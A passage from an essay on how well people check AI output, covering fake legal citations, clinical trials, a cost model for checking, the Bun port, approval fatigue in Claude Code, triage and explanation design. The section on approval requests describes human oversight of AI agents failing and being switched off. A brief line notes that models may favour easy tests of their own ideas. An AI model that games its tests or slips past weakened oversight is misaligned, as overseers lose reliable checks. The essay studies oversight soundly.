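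The database cannot provide a false acceptance rate, because Charlotin includes only decisions in which a court dealt with the invented material. He therefore misses the fakes that nobody caught and those that lawyers removed before filing. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, used an earlier count to calculate one documented case for every 41,000 American lawsuits. That rate is reassuring about the courts as a whole, and Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. But the rate does not show how often people who use AI for a filing fail to check its output, because most of those lawsuits may have involved no AI.

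Most of the people in the database are also not lawyers, as Hicks points out. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a British barrister's collection of confirmed and suspected incidents, 64 per cent of the entries concern people representing themselves and 18 per cent concern lawyers. Someone without a lawyer may not know that such a citation needs checking, or how to check it.

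The lawyers are harder to excuse. Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that lawyers have kept citing invented cases despite court orders on the use of AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Even a personal warning may not be enough. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama attorney who learned that he had cited an invented case and promised not to do it again. A judge noted that he then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence".

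*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who learned that the quotations in his brief did not exist, although the cases were real. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 in November 2026.

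Someone else had already noticed the error, and the published decisions contained the independent evidence. But he still had to open them and compare them with his argument, which Brinsa remarks was harder than changing the punctuation.

Errors of this kind may become more common. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law. A clerk can find an invented case in seconds, but to catch a false account of a real case, someone has to read the case and understand what it decided.

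Scientists do not appear to check their references much better. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found that references to nonexistent works rose sharply after language models came into wide use. Yin conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction. Authors, and often reviewers and editors, see a paper's references, but each person may assume that another has checked them.

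### Where people check well

Some professionals catch most of the errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an AI program that suggested a diagnosis. The program was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists adopted the program's error and lost accuracy as a result in only 12 of those 120 readings.

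One in ten is a low rate, especially since one might expect people to check less carefully when a program is right 98 per cent of the time. It probably slightly understates how often pathologists accepted wrong output, because it leaves out cases where they would have made the same mistake unaided.

Doctors also seem to keep their own judgement in some ordinary clinical work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics of a chatbot that prepares patients' information for specialists. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of specialists who used the chatbot from those of colleagues who worked without it, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. If the specialists had been copying the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have looked different from their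 colleagues'.

That is good evidence that people did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence that they checked its output well. The analysis did not separately examine the cases where the chatbot was wrong, so a few errors that people adopted could easily go unnoticed among many ordinary notes.

The dermatologists who saw no support in CORA's sources are a better comparison because they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. The mathematicians who found fundamental flaws in most of Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems are too, although nobody knows how many flaws they missed.

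In all of these tasks except perhaps the chatbot trial, the person could reach a judgement from material the AI had not written. The pathologist had the tissue, the dermatologist had already written down an answer, and the mathematician could work through the proof. They also knew that judging the output was their job, unlike a lawyer who thinks the citations in a brief are already finished. Steyvers and colleagues' participants, by contrast, mostly had nothing to check the model's explanation against.

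Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had the mammograms and still followed wrong AI suggestions, so having the material to check is not enough. They were choosing between neighbouring categories on a scale, where a reader can easily dismiss a disagreement with the AI as a matter of opinion. The conflict is plainer when a pathologist sees one kind of tumour and the program names another. The trials were not designed to test this explanation, and differences in the AI's errors may matter just as much.

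## When checking is worth its cost

The pathologists in the lung trial adopted a wrong diagnosis only about one time in ten. That is a good record, but to decide whether such checks are worth making, a hospital also needs to know how often the program is right, how much a right answer helps, how much harm a wrong one does and how long a check takes. A short calculation with these quantities shows that a fairly careful check can be worse than ignoring the AI, and can also be worse than trusting it.

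### The value of a check

Suppose the clinic manager regularly asks an AI system for ways to save staff time, and counts everything in hours. Let p be the chance that a proposal is sound. The clinic gains V hours from each sound proposal she accepts and loses L hours from each unsound one she accepts. If she checks, she accepts a share h of the sound proposals and a share f of the unsound ones, so f is her false acceptance rate. Each check takes c hours.

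She can check every proposal, accept them all unchecked, or ignore the AI and carry on as before.

| What she does | Average yield per proposal |
|---|---|
| Checks | phV − (1 − p)fL − c |
| Trusts | pV − (1 − p)L |
| Ignores | 0 |

In the top row, phV is the gain from sound proposals she accepts, and (1 − p)fL is the loss from unsound ones she fails to catch. Trusting means accepting everything, so h and f both become 1 and the cost of the check disappears. Of the proposals she accepts after a check, the fraction that are sound is ph/(ph + (1 − p)f).

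The formula counts a rejected proposal as worth nothing, so it leaves out the value of wrong ideas that prompt better ones and of what the manager learns by checking. Engelbart would have considered that learning the purpose of checking. The manager would also have to guess p and f, since people can rarely measure them in ordinary work.

### When most proposals are unsound

Suppose she asks for unusual ideas and only one in ten is sound, so p is 0.1. A rate that low is plausible, since only 13 of the 200 Aletheia answers that mathematicians could classify solved the problem Erdős had in mind. A sound idea saves 100 hours, an unsound one wastes 50, and a check takes 5. The manager accepts 90 per cent of the sound ideas and 20 per cent of the unsound ones.

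Sound ideas then gain her 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9 hours per proposal. She loses 0.9 × 0.2 × 50 = 9 hours to the unsound ideas she accepts, and checking takes another 5. This leaves her with a net loss of 5 hours per proposal, so she would do better not to ask. She rejects four out of five unsound ideas, but only a third of the ideas she accepts are sound, because the AI produces nine unsound ideas for every sound one.

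A more accurate check would help more than a quicker one, since even a check that took no time would only break even. If she accepted only 2 per cent of the unsound ideas, checking would yield 3.1 hours per proposal and 83 per cent of the accepted ideas would be sound. Checking would break even at a false acceptance rate of just under 9 per cent. The pathologists' rate was slightly higher than this, and the rate for the dermatologists who used CORA was much higher, at 35 per cent. Both groups worked on other tasks with a far more reliable AI, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how demanding the standard is.

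A slightly better AI would also make checking worthwhile. If her false acceptance rate stays at the original 20 per cent, checking is worthwhile once more than 15 per cent of the AI's ideas are sound.

### When nearly all proposals are sound

Suppose she asks for routine improvements and 95 per cent are sound, with everything else as in the first case. Trusting the AI yields 92.5 hours per proposal and checking yields 80. On average, the check prevents 2 hours of losses, but it takes 5 hours and loses another 9.5 because she wrongly rejects some sound proposals.

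The answer changes when an error is expensive. If the proposals are changes to the booking software, and a faulty one could wipe the clinic's records at a cost of 5,000 hours, checking yields 30.5 and trusting yields −155. In general, checking beats trusting when

(1 − p)(1 − f)L > p(1 − h)V + c.

The left side is the loss that the check prevents, and the right side is the loss it causes by rejecting sound proposals and taking time. In this example, checking becomes worthwhile when accepting an unsound proposal loses her more than about 363 hours. Above 8,050 hours, the losses from unsound proposals that the check misses are too large, and she should ignore the AI.

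With her original accuracy, the best policy depends on p and L as follows:

| Loss from an unsound proposal | Ignore the AI | Check | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | p below 15% | p from 15% to 70% | p above 70% |
| 5,000 hours | p below 92% | p from 92% to 99.6% | p above 99.6% |

A rule that a person must check everything would therefore waste effort on tasks where the AI is reliable and errors matter little. It could also do harm where errors are very serious, if knowing that a person would check the work led people to use an AI they should not have used.

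### Engelbart's contractors

The formula treats proposals one at a time, as if the manager could always find another five hours. Engelbart considered what happens when she cannot. In the 1962 report he compared a person's capabilities to a network of contractors. Each contractor plans a job, writes the specifications, hands the work to subcontractors and supervises them, and the subcontractors do the same. Only those at the bottom do what he called "production work". The contractors above them are a necessary burden, because nobody would miss them if those at the bottom somehow knew what to do and when.

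Engelbart then supposed that contractors and production workers do the same kind of work, understanding things and solving problems, and share a limited supply of talent, so any talent used for supervising is unavailable for production. In the H-LAM/T system, one person fills every supervisory post, moving between them and learning most of them by trial and error. Changing the plan adds to the load, because each contractor involved must restudy the situation and revise the specifications. Engelbart thought the freedom to change plans was worth this burden, but he warned that in complex work, understanding the job and planning it well may be harder than doing it.

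Engelbart hoped that computers would lighten the supervising and leave people more time for production. AI agents often take over the production instead, and the person supervises all day. This is a gain as long as supervising the agent takes less effort than doing the work. But a company can add more agents whenever it likes, and the person supervising them still has the same number of hours.

In the case of the booking software, a manager with 40 hours a week can check eight proposals, which yields 244 hours in total. If the AI produces 100, she has to leave the other 92 alone, because accepting them unchecked would lose 155 hours each. She could instead spend 24 minutes on each of the 100, but that would be worse than ignoring the AI unless she still caught about two thirds of the unsound proposals.

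### More than anyone can read

Programmers met this problem first. A colleague usually reads a change before it goes into a program, a practice called code review. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus argues that review works only when author and reviewer handle code at a similar speed. A competent developer writes a few hundred careful lines a day, while a language model writes that many in seconds. Monperrus predicts that reviewers who fall behind will cut corners and eventually approve everything. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he concludes that AI should do the reviewing too.

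A striking example is Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had Anthropic's Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and the translation took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak. To read just the original in that time, Sumner would have had to read about 100 lines a minute, eight hours a day without a break. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines, which he would have had to read at about 190 lines a minute. At ten lines a minute, reading the new code would have taken him 210 working days.

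Sumner read a lot of the new code beside the old, but he did not try to read it all. He mostly supervised the process; in Engelbart's terms, he had moved up to supervising the contractors. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work, and Sumner checked whether they were catching differences from the original. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions that had caused the fault and let Claude fix the code. He accepted the result only after it had passed Bun's existing automated tests, which make more than a million checks.

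The port broke 19 things that had worked before, and the team has fixed them all. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and the 19 are only the faults that somebody noticed. Still, this is a good result for a million lines, and reading every line might not have improved it much. One of the faults came from a line that looked nearly the same in both languages. Rust leaves that line out of the finished program, along with a necessary step inside it. Someone comparing the two versions could easily have approved it.

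Bun was a favourable case because the new program was meant to do what the old one did. A team that asks an AI for a new feature has no earlier version to test it against.

Scientific journals are in a harder position. Two or three volunteers review a typical paper, which Monperrus points out was manageable because people could write only so fast. He estimates that an AI can draft fifty papers in the time a careful reader takes to assess one. Editors cannot easily hand the reading to AI either. According to *The Verification Bottleneck*, AI systems detect only 21 per cent of the errors in manuscripts. Newer systems may well do better, but a paper about a new experiment doesn't come with tests like Bun's.

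### Requests for approval

A person can also run out of attention when each check is tiny. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

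That figure is weak evidence by itself, because if 97 per cent of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of them. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, testers were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused. In the formula, f was therefore 86 per cent, so the check prevented little of the loss.

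The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, but this does not explain the decline, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions.

Many users had already stopped checking. By June 2026 about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a request for approval, and nearly all of that half had written one broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off. In August Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. That check had blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands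 in the experiment. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users behave quite differently when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole piece of work, rejecting 39 per cent of plans. This suggests that the same people will look closely when a request is about something they care about and can understand. The figure doesn't measure how well people catch errors, because some of the rejected plans were probably sound but not what the user wanted.

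### Why checks stay expensive

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory on the difference between what AI can produce and what people can check. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work.) The cost of having AI do a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person verify the result is

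cost = w × t / S,

where w is the expert's wage, S is the expert's experience, and t is the time it takes for the truth about the result to come out. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, because the program will not run. An investor may wait years to find out whether a company was a good choice, and whoever approved the investment is responsible for it all that time.

Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee the outcome without waiting for it. But experts are scarce, so they charge more. If a reviewer with twice the experience of another checks in half the time but earns three times the wage, her check costs one and a half times as much. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect expert checks to become unaffordable for some tasks.

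They sort tasks by whether AI can do them more cheaply than people and whether anyone can afford to verify the result:

| | Verification is affordable | Verification is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| AI is not cheaper | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues expect the runaway risk zone to grow, partly because a firm that skips a check often does not bear the consequences. In the clinic example, suppose 95 per cent of proposals are sound and an unsound one loses 5,000 hours, 50 of them the clinic's and the rest its patients'. The clinic gains 92.5 hours per proposal by trusting the AI and 80 by checking, so it drops the check. But the clinic and its patients together lose 155 hours per proposal when it trusts the AI. Catalini and colleagues would use liability law and compulsory insurance to make firms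 bear more of such losses, giving them a reason to pay for checks.

This argument is persuasive, and it does not depend on AI becoming as powerful as they expect. Their broader forecast of a "Hollow Economy", in which output soars but brings little real benefit, is less convincing. They do not estimate the costs in their equations from data, and they assume that only the work people can afford to verify adds to productive output. That assumption seems too strict, because an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time about cheap, routine matters saves the clinic a great deal even if nobody checks it.

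Their account fits how people have adopted AI so far. Murray observes in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that people have mostly used it for work they can check quickly, such as summaries, images and code. Bun's million lines suggest that code is no longer quick to check unless it comes with good tests.

### Sampling and triage

People don't have to check everything AI produces. Factories inspect only a sample of their products, and hospitals use triage to treat the most urgent patients first. Catalini and colleagues accept that sampling and triage are inevitable, but they warn that the verified share of the work will shrink as AI produces more. This need not be a problem if people check the right things.

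Suppose the clinic manager receives 100 proposals, each with a 95 per cent chance of being sound. An error in any of 90 of them would waste 50 hours, and an error in any of the other ten would waste 5,000. She has time to check ten.

| Policy | Total yield in hours |
|---|---|
| Trust all 100 | 6,775 |
| Check ten at random and trust the rest | 6,848 |
| Check all 100, if she could find the time | 7,505 |
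| Check the ten risky ones and trust the rest | 8,630 |

Triage is better even than checking every proposal, because checking the routine ones takes more time than it saves. It is also still worthwhile if she misjudges some proposals. If she recognised only five of the risky proposals and spent her other five checks on routine ones, she would still gain 7,640 hours.

Some programmers already work like this. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer called Kai, who uses Claude Code's automatic check for all his programming, often in three or four sessions at once. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's code for him, he approves each review himself, because that work affects other teams. Anthropic presumably chose a satisfied customer, so his example shows that triage is practical but is weak evidence of how many errors it misses.

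The weakness of triage is that the manager has to judge the stakes of a proposal before she has looked at it closely. Her model's advice to stop the reminder calls looked like a minor saving. Sorting the proposals also gives her another supervisory job on top of all the others she already does. If she gives the sorting to an AI, it may be unsound too.

Random sampling does badly in the table because ten random checks reach, on average, only one of the risky proposals. It is more useful for estimating p, though it does this best when errors are common. If every proposal in a large batch could waste 5,000 hours, trusting the batch would break even at an error rate of about 2 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower than that, the manager would have to check about 150 random proposals and find them all sound. Even that result would leave her less than 95 per cent confident,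 because she accepts a fifth of the unsound proposals she checks.

*The Verification Bottleneck* recommends a form of triage for science. It would choose which claims to check first using prediction markets (in which people bet on whether a finding will hold up), statistical thresholds, and searches for anomalies. Each claim would also carry a status based on how thoroughly someone has verified it. The status is needed because triage leaves unchecked claims in circulation, and other researchers need to know which ones they are.

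### Longer tasks

AI systems are also taking on longer pieces of work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures this with a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, and the updated chart, which adds much longer tasks, shows some abilities still improving exponentially.

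Longer tasks can be at least as worthwhile to delegate to an AI as shorter ones, even when a person has to check the result. Suppose she delegates a job that would take her 20 hours, checks the result perfectly, and does the job herself if the AI has failed. If the AI succeeds half the time, she saves 10 hours on average, minus the time spent checking. For a one-hour job, she saves half an hour, minus the checking time. In both cases, delegating saves time if checking takes less than half as long as doing the work. Longer tasks are therefore a problem only where checking time grows at least as fast as task length.

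But failures may get harder to deal with. METR (2026) warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work that people can automate. The AI may need help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so helping it will take more work each time. If each failure takes more than twice as long to deal with, the person will spend more time supervising than before.

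METR also notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify. This agrees with the formula, under which trusting an AI is worthwhile only if p is greater than L/(V + L). That threshold is 98 per cent when the loss from an error is 49 times the gain from a success. Published time horizons do not show whether a model is that reliable. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring a horizon at 99 per cent would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It also found that agents do substantially worse when someone assesses their work as a whole than when a program scores it, so work that passes the tests may still disappoint the person who asked for it.

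The gains are smaller in work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's researchers considered none of them useful. For proposals like these, p is close to zero and every check is a loss, but the researchers had to check them to find that out.

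## How an AI can make its output easier to check

How long a check takes depends partly on how the AI sets out its work. If the clinic manager has to work out the reasoning behind a paragraph of advice before she can test it, she may not bother. Engelbart described a remedy in 1962, although he meant it for people's own arguments.

### Three questions about a statement

In the fictional demonstration, Joe has the visitor dictate some thoughts about the system, and they come out in a jumble. He explains that people write an argument as a string of statements, one after another, but the reasoning seldom has that shape. The sixth statement may rest on the first and the fourth and have nothing to do with the fifth. Engelbart has Joe name three questions that a reader might ask about any statement:

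- "What's this?" is about the statement's meaning. The computer can show the definition of a term, or break a long sentence into a diagram.
- "How come?" is about its basis. The visitor picks out the earlier statements that matter most to this one, and Joe connects them to it with antecedent links. The computer then clears everything else off the screen.
- "So what?" is about its use. The computer follows the same links in the opposite direction and shows which statements rest on this one.

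Each antecedent can have its own antecedents, and the chain ends at premises, accepted facts and objectives. The computer can also draw the whole argument as a network of dots and lines, and the reader can point at a dot to see its statement.

### The advice about the reminder calls

As a linked argument, the model's advice to the clinic manager would look like this:

| | Statement | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
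| 1 | Patients who got a reminder call missed more appointments than those who did not. | Booking records |
| 2 | The two groups of patients were otherwise alike. | Nothing |
| 3 | The calls make patients more likely to miss appointments. | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | The calls irritate people. | 3 |
| 5 | The calls take up staff time. | Staff rota |
| 6 | The clinic should stop the calls. | 3 and 5 |

The manager starts at statement 6, asks "How come?" and arrives at statement 3, which depends on 1 and 2. She can confirm statement 1 by counting entries in the booking records. Statement 2 has no stated support. When she asks "So what?" about it, she finds that 3 and 6 both depend on it, so if it is false, the recommendation has no support. She can ask the receptionists about it, because they decide who gets a call.

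She can skip checking statement 4 because nothing else depends on it. It is the one she would be most likely to argue about, since everyone has an opinion on being telephoned. Asking "So what?" saves her a check, which matters when she has only a few hours.

However, the original advice never mentioned statement 2. In Engelbart's report, people choose the links, and the computer only stores and displays them. Koon suggests that AI could draw such diagrams itself, but a language model that missed an assumption when writing the advice may miss it again when drawing the diagram, and link statement 3 only to statement 1.

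Even then, the manager can check each link in the diagram by asking whether the conclusion could be false while everything above it is true. Patients who were called could miss more appointments for many reasons, so statement 1 alone is not enough to establish the conclusion. This check takes some skill, but much less than finding the gap in a fluent paragraph.

### Explanations that let people verify

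Having an AI explain its answers has helped people notice its mistakes less than designers hoped. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, cites a 2021 study in which explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Fok and Weld collected 29 results from recent studies and looked for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. In 21, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and the pair did not do better than either alone. In three, the pair did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and the pair did better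 than either alone.

Their main example is a maze. An AI reports that there is a way through and draws the path. Anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. In many computer science problems, finding a solution may likewise take an enormous search, but checking one is easy. If the line does cross a wall, that path is wrong, but the AI's claim may still be right because there may be another way through.

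An explanation of this kind can make even a very unreliable AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that identifies pictures correctly only 10 per cent of the time, but whose explanations show at once whether it is right. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time without the AI can accept its correct answers and judge the other pictures themselves, which raises their accuracy to 82 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). Someone who is right half the time rises to 55 per cent. These gains are small, and the calculation leaves out the time spent rejecting nine answers in ten.

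The explanation also doesn't have to describe how the AI reached its answer. The path through the maze is just as easy to check if the AI found it by luck. A language model's account of its reasoning may not match what produced the answer, but this makes the mismatch less worrying, at least for a single decision. Someone who wants to predict where the model will fail next still needs an accurate account of its reasoning.

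One weakness of the argument is that Fok and Weld sorted the published studies themselves, and it is easier to judge that an explanation allowed verification when one already knows that people did well with it. An explanation can also expose a mistake without letting anyone verify the answer, as when a program diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld accept such cases but think they are rare, because an AI is often wrong for a plausible reason, as it was at the clinic. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, which can lead a person to reject a correct answer.

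Many decisions have no answer that anyone could verify at the time. A judge estimating whether a prisoner will reoffend cannot look up the answer, however well the AI explains itself. In such cases, an AI can at most help the judge verify the premises.

### Sources for single claims

The most familiar aid is a citation. It works best when the AI attaches it to one claim and shows the cited passage next to that claim. In Fok and Weld's example, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in an encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace. If the reader trusts the encyclopaedia, that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. Two of the five successes in their collection were experiments on trivia and Wikipedia questions.

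The same highlighting fails with a different question. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review whose writer is "stunned" by the special effects but concludes that the film is terrible. The AI highlights the praise and classifies the review as positive. Every highlighted word is in the review, but the reader has to read the rest to find out that the classification is wrong.

AI answers often cite real sources that don't support their claims. In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the answers of four AI search engines against the pages they cited. On average, the citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and 74.5 per cent of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. Current search engines probably do better, but a reader still has to open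 the cited page to see whether it supports the claim.

Suppose the clinic's model had cited a survey in which people said they disliked reminder calls. A manager who opened the survey might find that it was real but about calls from a bank. Or it might be about clinics and support statement 4, which would make the advice look well founded even though the advice does not depend on that statement. Similarly, when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most of the dermatologists who used CORA gave up a correct one.

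A citation therefore helps most when it supports the premise on which the conclusion depends, and a designer could have the program mark any premise without a citation. At the clinic, this would have made statement 2 stand out, if the model had written it down.

### Confidence and guesswork

An AI can also state how sure it is of an answer, as a percentage or in words, and the wording can affect how much people rely on it. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less and got more questions right. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

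Steyvers and colleagues and later reviewers found that a model's confidence only roughly separates right answers from wrong ones, and that its prose often fails to convey even that rough distinction. A single confidence figure for a whole answer is also hard to use, because it doesn't show the reader which parts are doubtful.

In a linked argument, the model can give a probability for each premise, and the manager can use these to check the conclusion. If the model gives statement 1 a probability of 99 per cent and statement 2 a probability of 60 per cent, the chance that both are true is at most 60 per cent. If it still gives statement 3 a probability of 90 per cent, that figure must rest on some other reason, which the manager can ask for.

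Labelling each statement as a guess or a finding is a cruder version of the same aid, and perhaps a more reliable one. If the model chooses the labels, it can label a guess as a finding. A designer could instead define a finding as a statement whose antecedent links all end at something the reader can open, such as a record, a calculation or a published passage, and count everything else as a guess. This rule requires no knowledge of the subject, so a program can apply it. Statement 1 would count as a finding, and statements 2, 3, 4 and 6 as guesses. A statement linked to a source that doesn't support it would still pass, so someone has to open the sources.

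### Counterarguments

Joe shows the visitor how the computer can display two opposing arguments side by side, each squeezed into half the width of the screen. Fok and Weld describe a similar modern approach, which they call evaluative AI. It presents evidence for and against several options without recommending any, so that the person has to stay involved. Koon proposes much the same thing as an alternative to systems that "recommend-and-defend".

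The maze shows why the alternatives matter. Suppose it has three exits and a person wants to know which is nearest. An AI that draws only the path to the exit it picked has not helped much, because the person still has to find the other two paths. If it draws the shortest path to each exit, the person can compare their lengths. Fok and Weld predicted this but did not test it. If the model at the clinic had listed possible reasons for the pattern, it would probably have included how receptionists choose whom to call, and the manager could have asked about that the same afternoon.

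Arguments on both sides do not help a reader who cannot check either. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people arguments for a right and a wrong answer to hard questions about long passages, and the arguments did not make people's answers more accurate. A language model, including one used as a separate critic to look for faults, can also write a decent case against a sound proposal, so a manager who gives every objection equal weight will reject more good ideas.

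### A test that the idea could fail

The model can also propose a test of its idea and name the result that would prove the idea wrong. The manager can then check the idea by observation, even if she can't judge the argument for it. A bad test, however, gives her unjustified confidence.

Suppose she gives a 50 per cent chance to each of two explanations, that the calls put patients off and that the call list consists of unreliable patients. The model suggests checking whether the called patients also missed more appointments the year before. Another year of data may look impressive, but both explanations predict that they did, so the result leaves each at 50 per cent.

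The month of coin tosses to decide who on the list gets a call is a much better test. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that patients who get calls will miss more appointments than the rest if calls put patients off, as the model proposes, and a 10 per cent chance if the list is merely full of unreliable patients. If the called patients did miss more, the probability that the model's explanation is right would rise from 50 to 90 per cent; otherwise it would fall to 10 per cent.

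A test is useful when rival explanations predict different results. A model may favor easy tests if its training rewarded passing them, as it did for the programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The tests used in the translation of Bun were more trustworthy partly because they already existed, so Claude could not choose easy ones.

### Making people think first

All these aids depend on people using them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make sure they do. Their method, cognitive forcing, comes from medicine, where a checklist or a compulsory pause interrupts a doctor's first impression.

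The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour, choosing from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right about the main ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants worked without it. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these were also told when its confidence was low. The rest used one of three forcing designs. They had to answer first and could then revise, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

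| | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who got the ingredient right when the AI was wrong. People who used these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, and adding the confidence statement made no significant difference.

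Forcing also did not improve results over all the meals. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of them, the averages imply that when it was right, people got the ingredient right about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and 72 per cent without. This rough estimate suggests that people who resisted more bad advice also rejected some good advice. Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

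The experiment also bears on Fok and Weld's argument. When the AI erred, it had failed to recognise the main ingredient, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have seen that something was missing. Few people did, even though about half of those without AI found the right ingredient. Giving people an explanation they can check is evidently not enough if they don't stop to check it.

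Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that worked best, though the dislike was mild. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, people rated the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 on average and the plain explanations 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance, but they found the forcing designs significantly more complex. Across the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more also did worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses its design by user ratings could therefore easily choose a worse one.

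What people tolerate during fifteen minutes of paid work is a poor guide to what they will tolerate every day. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that doctors and lawyers may accept such obstacles when the stakes are high, but that consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort, no matter how much that effort would improve their decisions.

Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2 to 11 per cent among those who enjoy such thinking most. Among the others, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient, so the inequality appeared mainly in the harder part of the task.

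### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

A designer can build links and pauses into a program, but whether a model admits a doubt or raises an objection depends largely on its training. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents about how they want their models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of OpenAI's Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude in January 2026.

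Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values around which OpenAI has organised its document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts its rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. On the matters that affect a person's check, the two companies ask for similar things:

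| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Ask when a request is unclear, or when the person might not stand by it on reflection | Ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous |
| Uncertainty | Be truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about | Convey neither more nor less confidence than the model has |
| Disagreeing | Don't tell people what they seem to want to hear; warn them, then let them decide | Voice concerns, then respect the person's decision; don't give vague answers to avoid controversy |
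| The user's own reasoning | Point out overlooked consequences and help the person reflect, without deciding for them | Encourage independent thinking and respect the person's right to reach their own conclusions |

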